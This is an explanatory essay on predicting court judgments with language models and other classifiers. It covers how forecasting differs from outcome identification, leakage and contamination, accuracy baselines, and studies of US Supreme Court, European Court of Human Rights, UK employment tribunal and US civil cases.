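# Predicting court judgments with large language models: how reliable it is and whether it belongs in real cases

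## What predicting a court's judgment means and how it is scored

Legal judgment prediction is the research task of using a computer to predict the outcome of a court case from text or data about it. Scholars were using statistics to predict US Supreme Court decisions decades before chatbots were available. Researchers, law firms and members of the public now use large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

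Suppose an English employer dismisses a warehouse worker after a long sickness absence. She describes what happened to a chatbot and asks whether she will win a claim for unfair dismissal. Her employer has not yet responded and no tribunal has heard the case, so the chatbot's answer is a forecast, meaning a prediction made only from material that existed before the court decided. A year later the employment tribunal publishes its judgment, and a researcher gives the facts from it to the same model and asks who won. This is outcome identification, which means recovering an outcome from a text written after the decision, such as the judgment itself. The tribunal, by contrast, heard both sides, chose between their accounts, applied the law and gave reasons for an order that binds them. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) calls predicting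 a judgment "a very different task from actual decision-making", because the programs it covers guess from patterns of words.

In both forecasting and outcome identification, a model receives "the facts" and returns a result, but the facts differ, as Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. The worker knows only her side. Her employer will contest it, and witnesses may say new things at the hearing. The tribunal then decides which version to accept and writes down the facts that matter to the legal rule it is applying. That account does not exist until the tribunal has made up its mind, so nobody could have read it in advance. Of the 171 prediction papers Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, only about 7% used data suitable for forecasting. The problem is easy to miss because "prediction" in machine learning means assigning any label to an example, while lawyers take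 it to mean saying what will happen. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols had already proposed separate names for the tasks in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023).

Some courts consult software that estimates the chance that a defendant will reoffend. These risk scores differ from forecasts of judgments because they predict the defendant's conduct, so they are checked against what the defendant later does rather than against the court's judgment. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) groups both under predictions about the future but names them separately.

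### Prompting a model and training one

The worker is prompting, which means giving a general-purpose model a description and a question without changing the model. A researcher can prompt more systematically, with fixed wording and perhaps a few solved examples. The alternative is to train a model on past cases, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match known results. For example, Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, further trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments.

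Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested both approaches on claims like the worker's. They gave DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese model, a short summary of the facts and a description of the claim, and asked it to label the outcome as win, lose or other. They also trained simpler text classifiers on about 32,000 claims from the same tribunal. On a scale from 0 to 1 (macro-F1, explained below), DeepSeek scored 0.47 with no examples and 0.54 with five, while the best trained classifier scored 0.62. Law PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 0.51 using the same summaries. All of these summaries came from published judgments, so the results are better evidence of how prompting compares with training than of how well anyone would forecast a live claim.

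Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the answer. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which reordering the examples in a prompt changed performance by more than ten percentage points. A study reports the score for its own prompt, but the worker will write hers differently and probably leave out details a lawyer would have included.

### Leakage and contamination

Leakage is information in the input that reveals something about the outcome and would not be available when a real forecast is needed. If the summary of the worker's case contains the words "claimant failed to", it partly reveals the result. Watson and colleagues found that phrase among the strongest signals of a loss in one of their classifiers.

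Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the decided case or commentary on it, so the model may recall the result instead of inferring it. If the tribunal published the worker's judgment in 2023 and a developer trained a model on web text from 2024, the model might name the winner correctly even from a summary with no leaks. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the wider forecasting field, makes the same distinction, using "feature leakage" for leaks in the input and "parametric leakage" for contamination. The distinction matters because removing leaks from the input does not remove contamination.

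Contamination is hard to detect because developers rarely disclose their training data. One sign is that a model performs worse on material dated after its training data end. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from programming, where the original GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved most older problems from the competition site Codeforces but failed on newer ones. They add that the absence of such a drop is only weak evidence against contamination, because later material can reach a model through further training.

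Some evidence suggests that contamination matters less in law than elsewhere. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) asked Qwen3.5-35B to predict whether the party bringing the case would win in each of 100 recent US Supreme Court cases, as of a date between oral argument and decision. On their scale, a perfect forecaster scores 1 and one who always says 50% scores 0.75. The model scored 0.815 when told only to ignore later events, and 0.813 when it also had to review its own reasoning for later knowledge. The same review cut its score at ranking share returns during the Covid crash from 0.704 to 0.602, which suggests that it had been relying on memory for that task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Supreme Court forecasts depend very little on recall.

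That conclusion seems a little too strong. The method examines the reasons a model writes out, and a remembered result could affect the answer without appearing in those reasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their most thorough filter blocks such knowledge without removing it. A cleaner test uses cases decided after the training data end, but even that requires care if the model can search the web. On general forecasting questions, date-filtered searches still let through later material, which carried 17 to 19% of the weight in the models' reasoning.

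### Accuracy, baselines and the rest

Accuracy is the share of outcomes a forecaster gets right, and it means little without a comparison. If 100 workers bring claims and 70 of them fail, a rule that always predicts "dismissed" is 70% accurate. The accuracy of a trivial rule like this is called a baseline, and a forecasting program has to beat it before its own accuracy is evidence of skill.

Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the possible outcomes and gives rare and common ones equal weight. For each outcome one first works out two fractions. Precision is the share of the program's predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall is the share of the cases with that outcome that it caught. F1 combines them:

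F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The "always dismiss" rule has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1 for failed claims, so its F1 for them is about 0.82. It never predicts success, so its F1 for successful claims is 0. The average of the two F1 scores is about 0.41.

A program that correctly labels 48 of the 70 failures and 20 of the 30 successes has an accuracy of 68%, slightly worse than the trivial rule, but a macro-F1 of about 0.65, which is far better. Which is the better forecaster depends on what the user wants. A worker with a good claim would surely prefer the program, because it finds two-thirds of the winning claims and the rule finds none.

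Macro-F1 also has baselines, and they fall as the number of outcomes rises. In the employment collection that Watson and colleagues used, about 49% of claims lost, 40% won and 12% ended some other way. Answering "lose" every time would score about 0.22, so their 0.62 is much more impressive than it would be with two outcomes.

Neither measure accounts for how sure the forecaster was. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a chatbot gives 50 workers an 80% chance each, about 40 should win. If only 25 do, the chatbot is overconfident, though no single case could show this. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a forecaster who gave all 100 workers in the example above a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help tell a strong claim from a weak one.

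Human forecasts of court judgments are a weak baseline. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which litigants and their lawyers tended to be overconfident about their own cases.

### From Holmes to the Supreme Court forecasts

The idea that law involves predicting court decisions is much older than the computer. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that for a "bad man", who feels no moral duty to obey the law and only wants to know what will happen to him, the law consists of "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". His method of prediction was ordinary legal research in reports, treatises and statutes.

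Stiglitz, who tells this history, points out that if law is whatever we can predict, poor predictions leave the law with less content. H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, objected that Holmes had left out the people who accept rules and use them as guides to conduct. Holmes's theory fits judges least well, because a judge can hardly find out what the law requires by forecasting her own ruling. It works much better for people waiting for a judgment.

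Social scientists began to study judges' votes quantitatively in the 1940s. In the best-known forecasting contest, *The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal specialists for the Supreme Court's 2002 term. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004), a companion paper by the same team, gives the details. The model was trained on the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used six features of each case: the lower court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the ruling below was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner raised a constitutional argument. The team built classification trees from these features alone, without briefs or precedents. Each tree is a chain of simple questions ending in "affirm" or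 "reverse".

The study compared the model with 83 experts, including 38 former Supreme Court clerks. The experts could consult any source they liked and predicted only cases in their own fields. The team posted every forecast online before oral argument, so no forecast could have drawn on the decision. Across 68 cases, the model predicted 75.0% of outcomes correctly and the experts 59.1%.

The experts correctly predicted 67.9% of individual votes, slightly more than the model's 66.7%. They predicted fewer case outcomes correctly, largely because they misjudged the justices in the middle, especially Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. They also did better than the model on technical questions of judicial power, where the wording of a statute or an earlier ruling probably mattered more than the kind of party involved. The study covered a small sample from one term, and the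 team warned that the results might differ in another term with other experts.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, predicted cases from each term between 1816 and 2015 rather than from a single term. Their program averaged the output of many decision trees, and for each term they trained it only on earlier terms. It predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes correctly.

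The researchers were unusually careful about the baseline. Court-watchers usually guess "reverse" every time, which would have been right in 63% of cases over the latest 35 terms. That rule does badly on the nineteenth century, when the Supreme Court mostly affirmed, so the researchers built a stronger baseline that predicts whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten terms. It was right 67.5% of the time, less than three percentage points behind the program, even though it uses no information about the case being predicted. The program's advantage was nearly five points over the most recent century, but it shrank under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. The experts of 2002 look even worse when compared with the 63% figure, though the reversal rate varies from term to term.

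Whether an input counts as leakage can depend on when the forecast is needed. Katz and colleagues' program used the time between argument and decision, because quick rulings are often unanimous. They argue that this is fair because anyone following a pending case can watch the days pass and update the forecast. Stiglitz left the timing out of his own model because he wanted a forecast at the close of oral argument, when nobody knows how long the Court will take. Both choices are reasonable.

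### Who relies on the forecast

The material available for a prediction also depends on who needs it. The worker has her own account and a few letters. A law firm has its written submissions and perhaps years of similar files, and a judge has the evidence of both sides. Medvedeva and McBride argue that researchers should test a system on the material its intended users would have, because its score on one kind of input is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

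Wrong predictions can harm these users in different ways. Suppose the worker's claim would bring her £20,000 if she won, and her employer offers £8,000 to settle. A chatbot puts her chances at 80%, so the claim looks worth £16,000 and she refuses. If her real chance was 30%, she has turned down £8,000 for a claim worth £6,000, before counting legal costs and months of worry. If the chatbot instead wrongly tells her that she will lose, she may let the deadline pass, and nobody finds out that the claim was good. She has only one case, so she can't make up for either mistake with later successes.

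An insurer with a thousand such claims can tolerate many wrong forecasts as long as they err in both directions. Consistent errors in one direction are more harmful, because if every estimate is five points too low, the insurer will set aside about £1 million too little. A lawyer's position is closer to the worker's, because each client has a single case and the lawyer is responsible for the advice. Medvedeva and McBride note that lawyers seldom predict just "win" or "lose" and usually warn that the court may not believe the client or that the law may change.

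Using predictions raises a different problem for a court. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, accept that judges who used predictions might make fewer errors in the long run. But this would require large technical advances and a change in how lawyers understand the purpose of judging, from doing justice in the particular case towards lowering the overall error rate. A worker who loses because claims like hers usually lose gets little from that lower rate. Her case would also no longer be a fair test of the prediction, because a judge who follows a prediction makes it come true.

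## Human rights and employment cases: accuracy once the answer is removed

Much of the early research on predicting judgments from text used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. These judgments suit the research because they are available online, follow a fixed order of sections, and usually end in a finding of "violation" or "no violation".

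*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study. It used 584 cases under three articles of the Convention, on inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. Half of the cases had ended in a violation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers' program counted words and phrases of up to four words, grouped related phrases into topics, and learned which of these were associated with a violation. They trained it on nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every case had been tested. Accuracy averaged 79% and was highest, at 84%, for fair trials.

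In the legal press, Legal Futures' *The robot judge* soon compared the figure with the 75% that a statistical model had achieved on US Supreme Court cases and called the results similar. But the Supreme Court forecasts were public before oral argument, whereas the Strasbourg program used text that the Strasbourg court had published together with its decision.

Aletras and colleagues cut the formal ruling out of each judgment but kept the section headed "The Law", in which the Court gives its reasons. That section sometimes states the result, so a program could read the outcome there instead of predicting it. In *Palau-Martinez v. France* (2003), for example, the section includes the Court's finding that two articles were violated.

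This leak probably explains only part of the 79%. The program scored 62% when it read only the Law section, its lowest score for any single input, and 360 of the 584 cases had no such section. It scored 76% when it read only the account of the applicant's circumstances, and its top score came from combining that account with the topics. The Court writes that account too, and Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that its wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome".

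Aletras and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking the effect was small. The Court mostly relies on facts found by national courts, it has to appear impartial and so is unlikely to leave out a crucial event, and the parties seldom dispute its summary of the facts. These are good reasons to trust the summary as a record, but weaker reasons to think it keeps readers from inferring the result, because an accurate and fair summary can still devote most of its space to the facts that decided the case. They had no access to the applications, so they claimed only that the method could forecast real cases if judgments resemble the papers that the parties file.

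Very few applicants get as far as a judgment, either. In 2015 single judges turned away about 78,700 applications, and the Court gave 891 judgments on the merits. Someone deciding whether to apply therefore can't rely on the 79% figure.

### Later cases and earlier documents

Medvedeva and colleagues in Groningen say that references to the outcome in the 2016 input made its score too high. Members of the group had repeated the exercise in 2020 with more cases and without the Law section, and reached 75% accuracy across nine articles of the Convention. But that test mixed old and new cases at random, so the program could train on a judgment from 2016 and then be tested on one from 2010. When they trained it only on earlier cases and tested it on later ones, average accuracy for the three articles with the most cases fell from 77% to between 58% and 68%. The lowest figure came from a test with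 a ten-year gap, in which the program trained only on cases up to 2005 and so had far fewer to learn from. In the other tests it trained on cases up to 2013. Training on a sample of that size drawn from all years gave almost the same accuracy as training on the full set, so most of the loss in those tests seems to come from changes in the law and in the kinds of dispute that reach the Court.

Also in 2020, a program given only the surnames of the judges on the panel was right 65% of the time, compared with the 75% above and the 50% expected from guessing.

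Researchers can also use Strasbourg court documents to measure how much the judgment text itself contributes to accuracy. When an application looks serious enough to need a reply from the government, the Court publishes a "communicated case" summarizing the applicant's account and putting questions to the government, often years before the judgment. In a 2021 study, Medvedeva and colleagues matched these documents to the later rulings. They trained the same programs twice on the same cases, once on the facts section of the judgment and once on the communicated case, and always tested them on cases from a later year.

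The table gives macro-F1 for two of their three programs. The first is a phrase-counting classifier much like the one from 2016. The second, H-BERT, is an older type of neural language model, much smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots.

| Year of the rulings | Phrase counter, facts from the judgment | Phrase counter, earlier document | H-BERT, facts from the judgment | H-BERT, earlier document |
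|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

For rulings from 2019, H-BERT's score fell from 0.92 on text from the judgments to 0.64 on the earlier documents. It clearly beat the phrase counter on the judgment text but had almost no advantage on the earlier documents. The more powerful model had apparently learned to detect something that only the judgments contain.

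The results for 2020 do not fit the pattern, because the scores on judgment text collapsed as well. The researchers checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, and found no explanation. The other four years still support the pattern, but the 2020 results show that a program can fail suddenly on new cases for reasons nobody can identify.

In genuine forecasts of the Court's 2019 decisions, the best program was right 67% of the time. Always answering "violation" would have been right 58% of the time, since the Court found a violation in 311 of the 540 test cases. In 2020 the best program was right 65% of the time, slightly worse than the 67% it would have scored by always answering "violation". The comparison is slightly unfair to the programs, because the researchers trained them on equal numbers of both outcomes, so they could not learn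 that violations are more common. Even so, an advantage of nine percentage points in a normal year is much smaller than a score of 0.92 suggests.

The drop has two possible causes, and the experiment cannot fully separate them. A communicated case lacks the hints that a judgment contains, but it also lacks the government's side. The programs were better at recognising violations than at recognising cases without one, as one would expect if they had read only the complaint. Length does not seem to explain the drop. The facts in judgments were slightly longer on average, but the phrase counter scored about as well after they were trimmed to match. The cause makes little difference to a would-be litigant, who has neither the hints nor the other side's evidence.

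Even these forecasts relied on text prepared by court staff, who write the communicated cases in a uniform style and include questions that often show how the Court sees the complaint in legal terms. Medvedeva and colleagues expect forecasts from other early documents to be harder. They cite an American experiment in which programs predicted whether the bar association would investigate complaints of misconduct against lawyers. The best F1 score was 0.52 using only the text of the complaints, and 0.70 when the programs also used codes that intake staff had added for the type of allegation.

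In *JURI SAYS*, the same group (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) describes a public website that uses its method to forecast pending Strasbourg cases from the communicated documents and shows each forecast next to the eventual decision. The forecasts were around 70% accurate, which again needs comparing with the share of violations in the same period.

Only 12 of the 171 papers in Medvedeva and McBride's review predicted decisions from documents that came before the judgment, mainly because courts seldom publish those documents.

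### Paragraph numbers and the word "represented"

Some of what a program learns from a judgment has nothing to do with the dispute. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, examined a collection of about 11,000 Strasbourg cases that other researchers had used. Of the roughly 7,000 training cases, 2,600 were applications the Court had declared inadmissible, for instance because the applicant had missed a deadline. The collection labelled them all "no violation", although the Court had never examined whether a violation took place.

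In the Court's inadmissibility decisions, the facts almost always open with a stock sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other judgments, that information is in a separate procedure section, which comes first and takes up the low paragraph numbers. A program can therefore recognise an inadmissible case from its paragraph numbers or the word "represented", and answer "no violation" without using anything about the complaint.

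Santosh and colleagues showed that a neural model relied on such cues. When they trained it with the paragraph numbers in place and then deleted the numbers from the test cases, its macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.51. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation could reverse the prediction. The 2016 study also counted inadmissible cases as non-violations, so similar cues may have helped its program.

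A model trained without the paragraph numbers scored 0.83 on the usual measure, slightly more than the original. Santosh and colleagues also asked an expert on the Court to mark the legally important paragraphs in a small sample of cases. The paragraphs that most influenced the model overlapped with the expert's by 32%, only slightly more than the 28% expected from picking paragraphs at random.

The researchers then tried to stop the model from using further cues. During training, a second program was trained to predict the accused state, the length of the text and the presence of suspect words from the main model's internal numbers, while the main model was trained to make those predictions fail. The overlap with the expert rose only to 34%. The researchers suspect that the model had started using other irrelevant cues that their method could not find. They compared it with a single expert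 on few cases, so the exact percentages mean little, but a model can clearly keep its score while the basis for its predictions remains unclear.

Researchers disagree about which cues are illegitimate. Santosh and colleagues tried to remove the identity of the accused state, because a judge may not rule against a government for being that government. Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately left it in. Some states violate particular rights often, and the state is known from the day of the application, so a forecaster has good reason to use it. A system that explains or supports legal decisions should not use the country, but one that only forecasts them may. Neither kind of system should use paragraph numbers, because they do not exist until the Court has written its decision.

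### How a judgment tells its facts

A researcher can delete paragraph numbers, but the effect of the judge's choice of facts is much harder to remove. Mahari, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *The Law and NLP*, argue that judges typically write the narrative in an opinion with an outcome in mind, so the facts in it cannot be neutral. They reviewed 171 papers on language technology for law and found that judgment prediction was the most common aim, at 20%. They consider it among the least useful to practising lawyers, partly because the facts are not neutral.

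The warehouse worker dismissed after a long sickness absence shows how this works. If the tribunal decides that her employer acted reasonably, the judgment will probably describe the three meetings at which managers discussed her return, the occupational health report and the lighter job she turned down. If the tribunal decides the other way, the judgment may mention the meetings in one sentence and spend a page on the report that nobody read before dismissing her. Both versions could be true and avoid words such as "failed" or "unfair", but a program trained on thousands of judgments could still learn that long descriptions of meetings go with defeat for the worker.

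This can happen even when the judge is unbiased. The judge has to justify the order to the losing party and perhaps to an appeal court, so the judgment has to set out the facts the order is based on. Santosh and colleagues note that court staff in Strasbourg draft the facts while the case is running but finalise them only after the Court has decided.

The problem is likely to be worse in an employment tribunal. Aletras and colleagues could point out that the Strasbourg court mostly takes its facts from national courts and that the parties seldom contest them. An employment tribunal hears the witnesses itself and writes the account it believes into the judgment as fact.

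### What 33,158 tribunal claims contained

Watson and colleagues set out to measure this kind of leakage in UK employment cases. One judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid holiday, so they split 13,253 published judgments into 33,158 claims and predicted the outcome of each.

The input for each claim was a summary of the facts, about 80 words long, and a description of the claim, usually about four words long, such as "discrimination due to age". Language models wrote both from the judgment, with instructions to leave statements of the outcome out of the summary. Another language model, DeepSeek v3.1, labeled the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert read the full judgments to label the 1,128 test claims.

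The label "lose" covered claims that the tribunal struck out, the worker withdrew or the parties settled, as well as claims defeated at a hearing. If the warehouse worker accepted £8,000 and the tribunal then recorded the settlement, she would count as having lost. A correct prediction of "lose" is therefore sometimes a prediction that a claim will settle, which is very different from telling a client that she will be defeated at a hearing.

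The best trained classifier outscored the law PhD students, 0.62 to about 0.51, but this is weaker evidence against lawyers' ability to predict outcomes than it seems. The classifier had been trained on 32,000 labelled claims from the same source, while the students were told to expect to spend about a minute and a half on each claim. A lawyer would be negligent to advise a client on the 80 words the students had to work from, and the students could not ask questions or look anything up.

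DeepSeek v3.1 scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. Contamination could have raised these scores, because the judgments are public and may have been in the training data. But v3.1 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might well do better with the same prompt.

The two students also marked claims where the input gave away the outcome. Of the 1,128 test claims, 289 (about a quarter) were marked by at least one student, even though the summaries were supposed to hide the result. Almost every classifier scored higher on these claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, which is consistent with leaked outcomes raising the other classifiers' scores, since a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed" reveals the outcome only when the words appear together.

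The remaining three-quarters may still have contained hints. The written guidance told the students to mark a claim when the text stated the outcome explicitly, so a summary saying that the worker "did not provide" a document could go unmarked.

### Three experiments with giveaway phrases

The best classifier used only the 5,000 most frequent three-word sequences. It gave each one a weight for or against every outcome, so the researchers could see which phrases mattered. DeepSeek then reviewed all 5,000 and flagged 200 (4%) that might reveal the result, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The flagged phrases tended to have unusually large weights.

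Watson and colleagues used the 200 phrases in three experiments. They report macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the original classifier scored 62.27.

The researchers first trained a classifier on the 200 phrases alone. It scored 56.07, only about six points below the original classifier and higher than the law students. They then masked the phrases in the test claims and tested the original classifier, trained on the full text. Its score fell to 60.85. Finally, they removed the phrases before training a new classifier from scratch, which scored 61.62.

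The giveaway phrases are almost enough on their own to predict the outcome, yet removing them lowered accuracy less than that would suggest. This is probably because a judgment that rejects a claim tends to show it in many places, so a classifier that loses one phrase can use another. Neighbouring phrases also overlap, so a classifier that can no longer use "claimant failed to" might still use "failed to show" if DeepSeek had not listed it too.

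The score of 56.07 is also too high for obvious leaks to explain. If a classifier got every claim the students had marked as leaking right and answered "lose" for the rest, it would score only about 51, given the mix of outcomes in this collection and assuming leaks are spread evenly across them. The 200 phrases must therefore carry information about claims the students considered clean. Some of that information could be subtle leakage, but some is probably legitimate, because the list includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the standard name for a claim over unpaid wages. The worker knows from the start that she is bringing such a claim, and if these claims often succeed, a forecaster should take that into account.

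### Whether useful signal survives

Watson and colleagues conclude from the small loss after retraining that models take shortcuts when they can but can still extract genuine legal signal without them. If so, researchers could keep using published judgments, provided they check for leaks. But the experiment shows only that the classifier could do without these particular 200 phrases. It is unknown what the classifier used instead, and the Strasbourg model, which kept its score after losing its paragraph numbers, gives reason to doubt that it was legal signal.

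The results depend heavily on how good the list was. A law professor and a PhD candidate each classified the same sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is close to chance. Watson and colleagues reply that the experiments need a list that catches most of the strong giveaways, and that a few wrong entries do no harm. That is a fair defence of the first experiment. The retraining experiment is more vulnerable to giveaways that DeepSeek missed among the other 4,800 phrases, and the sample included only ten of those, too few to rule out such errors.

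The differences are also small. With 1,128 test claims, chance would typically move a plain accuracy figure by about 1.4 percentage points. The versions of the classifier give the same answer on most claims, so comparisons between them are more precise than that figure suggests, but the study gives no margins of error. The gap between 60.85 and 61.62 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

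The larger problem is that masking phrases, even with a perfect list, does not undo a judge's selection of facts. In the example above, masking would leave both the pages about meetings and the page about the unread report unchanged. The summaries may make this worse, because a language model that compresses a whole judgment into 80 words will tend to keep the facts that the tribunal treated as decisive. The researchers also divided the claims by judgment rather than by date, so the result does not show how accurate the classifier would be on later cases.

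Strasbourg cases provide better evidence that outcomes can be partly predicted before a judgment. Programs that read only communicated cases, with no judgment text, beat the trivial rule by about nine points in both 2018 and 2019. The optimistic conclusion may well be right in a modest form. But the same programs were far less accurate on these cases than on judgments, and the tribunal study does not rule out a similar drop for employment claims. A direct test would use the worker's claim form and the employer's response form. Researchers cannot get these in bulk, although many American court filings are open to them.

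### Predicting the facts from the evidence

If the facts in a judgment come too late to help predict the outcome, a program could try to predict those facts first. In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) built a test of this from 657 Chinese civil cases of ten common types, including unpaid wages, leases and inheritance. For each case, they listed the plaintiff's requests, each side's evidence and what each piece of evidence was meant to prove.

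In one of the cases, a landlord sued a restaurant for unpaid rent. The landlord presented evidence that the restaurant was still there on 7 July. The restaurant produced a closure application and a chat record to show it had left on 31 May. The judge found that it had not moved out before 7 July and owed rent for June. He or she awarded the landlord about 35,800 yuan of the 142,000 claimed. Anyone predicting the result before trial would first have had to guess which date the judge would accept.

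Liu and colleagues compared three ways of predicting whether the court would grant each request fully, partly or not at all. In the first, a model predicted the result directly from the evidence. In the second, it first wrote out the facts it predicted the judge would find, then predicted the result. In the third, it was given the facts the judge actually found. Always answering "fully" would have been right for 39% of requests.

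| Model | From the evidence | With predicted facts added | From the judge's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |

Having the judge's facts raised the two strongest models' scores by five or six points. Liu and colleagues report that predicting the facts first closed 38.5% of the gap on average, but Qwen, the weaker model, raises that average considerably. It closed about a third of the gap for Claude and a sixth for GPT-4o. Two smaller models with legal training did worse than the trivial rule whichever method they used.

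The gap is much narrower than the one in Strasbourg, perhaps because nobody had trained these models on judgments with the answers attached. A program trained on thousands of rulings can learn how judges write when they are about to reject a claim, while a model that is only given a prompt has had less opportunity to learn this. The evidence lists may also have made the task easier than real forecasting. The researchers extracted them from the judgments, so they contain what the judge thought worth recording, and dropped cases in which the judge had described the evidence too vaguely. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be better at weighing conflicting documents.

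Even when given the facts as the judge stated them, the best model was wrong about 44% of the time, so fact-finding is only part of the difficulty. Many of these requests succeed in part, and predicting whether a court will grant all of a sum or only some of it can be hard even when the facts are settled.

The models also tended to predict a win for whichever side had filed evidence. In cases where the defendant had filed none, GPT-4o and Claude, using the method with predicted facts, were right 88% and 94% of the time when the plaintiff won everything. They were right only 30% and 19% of the time when the plaintiff lost everything. A worker who describes her dismissal to a chatbot before her employer has replied gives it similarly one-sided information.

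## American civil lawsuits: how far the record foretells the result

Many American court files are public, so researchers can forecast ordinary civil cases from documents that existed before the decision, which was not possible in the employment tribunal study. Lera and colleagues randomly sampled 102,721 civil cases begun between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts in 12 states. The files contained 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, the researchers predicted whether the plaintiff (the party who brought the case) would win, lose or settle, using only the record up to that point.

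A language model answers a fixed list of questions about each filing, such as who submitted it, how much money the plaintiff wants and whether a judge has ruled on a request to dismiss the case. It also writes a summary of at most 500 characters. A separate statistical model, made of many small decision trees, then makes the forecast, using 98 pieces of information about the case to assign a probability to each of the three outcomes. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well a chatbot would predict the winner from a pasted complaint.

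The most useful inputs describe how similar cases ended. For each filing, the program finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 earlier cases whose documents most resemble the case file so far, and calculates how often the plaintiff won. It uses only cases that had ended before the new one began. Lawyers make the same kind of comparison from experience. Information about the judge and the law firms added little, perhaps because their influence already shows in the documents and in the results of similar cases.

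Lera and colleagues removed the document that ended each case and everything else filed that day or later. They kept rulings made earlier in the case, because a lawyer following it could read them too. They trained the model on older cases and tested it on the 20% of cases that began most recently.

### How often the forecasts were right

The model was right for 61% of about 140,000 test documents. Always answering "settlement" would have been right for 45%. This 16-point lead looks better than the Strasbourg programs' nine-point lead in a normal year, though the Strasbourg cases had only two possible outcomes.

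Much of this success comes from predicting settlements rather than court decisions. The model correctly identified 84% of the documents from cases that settled, but only 57% of its settlement predictions were right. These figures imply that it predicted settlement for about two-thirds of all documents, and that correct settlement predictions made up about three-fifths of all its correct predictions.

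The model was much worse at identifying cases that plaintiffs won. It predicted a win for only 40% of the documents from those cases, and a settlement or a defeat for the rest. When it did predict a win, it was right 77% of the time.

The model was right for 97% of the documents where it gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, and for 95% of those where it gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of losing. Together, these groups made up only about one document in twenty. Some of these cases may have been obvious to any lawyer. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are never seriously contested, for example because the defendant does not respond and the court enters judgment by default.

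Accuracy also depends on where the model is used. When the researchers trained it on cases from some states and tested it on cases from others, accuracy fell to 54%.

### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

To find out which cases are hard to predict, Lera and colleagues needed a single number for how uncertain each forecast was. They used entropy, which is zero when a forecast puts all its probability on one outcome and rises as the probability spreads out. If the three probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the entropy is

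H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model gives a plaintiff a 70% chance of winning, a 20% chance of settling and a 10% chance of losing. Then

H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The maximum entropy for three outcomes is ln 3, or about 1.10, when each outcome has a one-in-three chance. A forecast of 50% for a win, 50% for a settlement and 0% for a loss has an entropy of about 0.69. That is lower than the 0.80 of the 70/20/10 forecast, even though its most likely outcomes have only a 50% chance each, because it rules out a loss. The average forecast in the study had an entropy slightly above 0.80, so the 70/20/10 example is fairly typical.

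By this measure, tort cases, which include most injury claims, were the easiest to predict. Employment cases were in the middle, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest. State cases were easier than federal ones, probably because state courts handle so many routine claims. Cases with a company on either side were harder than those between individuals. These and a few other basic characteristics accounted for 35% of the variation in entropy.

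Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the people involved. A defendant who has already decided to pay, for example, knows how the case will end even if the model's forecast is uncertain.

### More information and longer files

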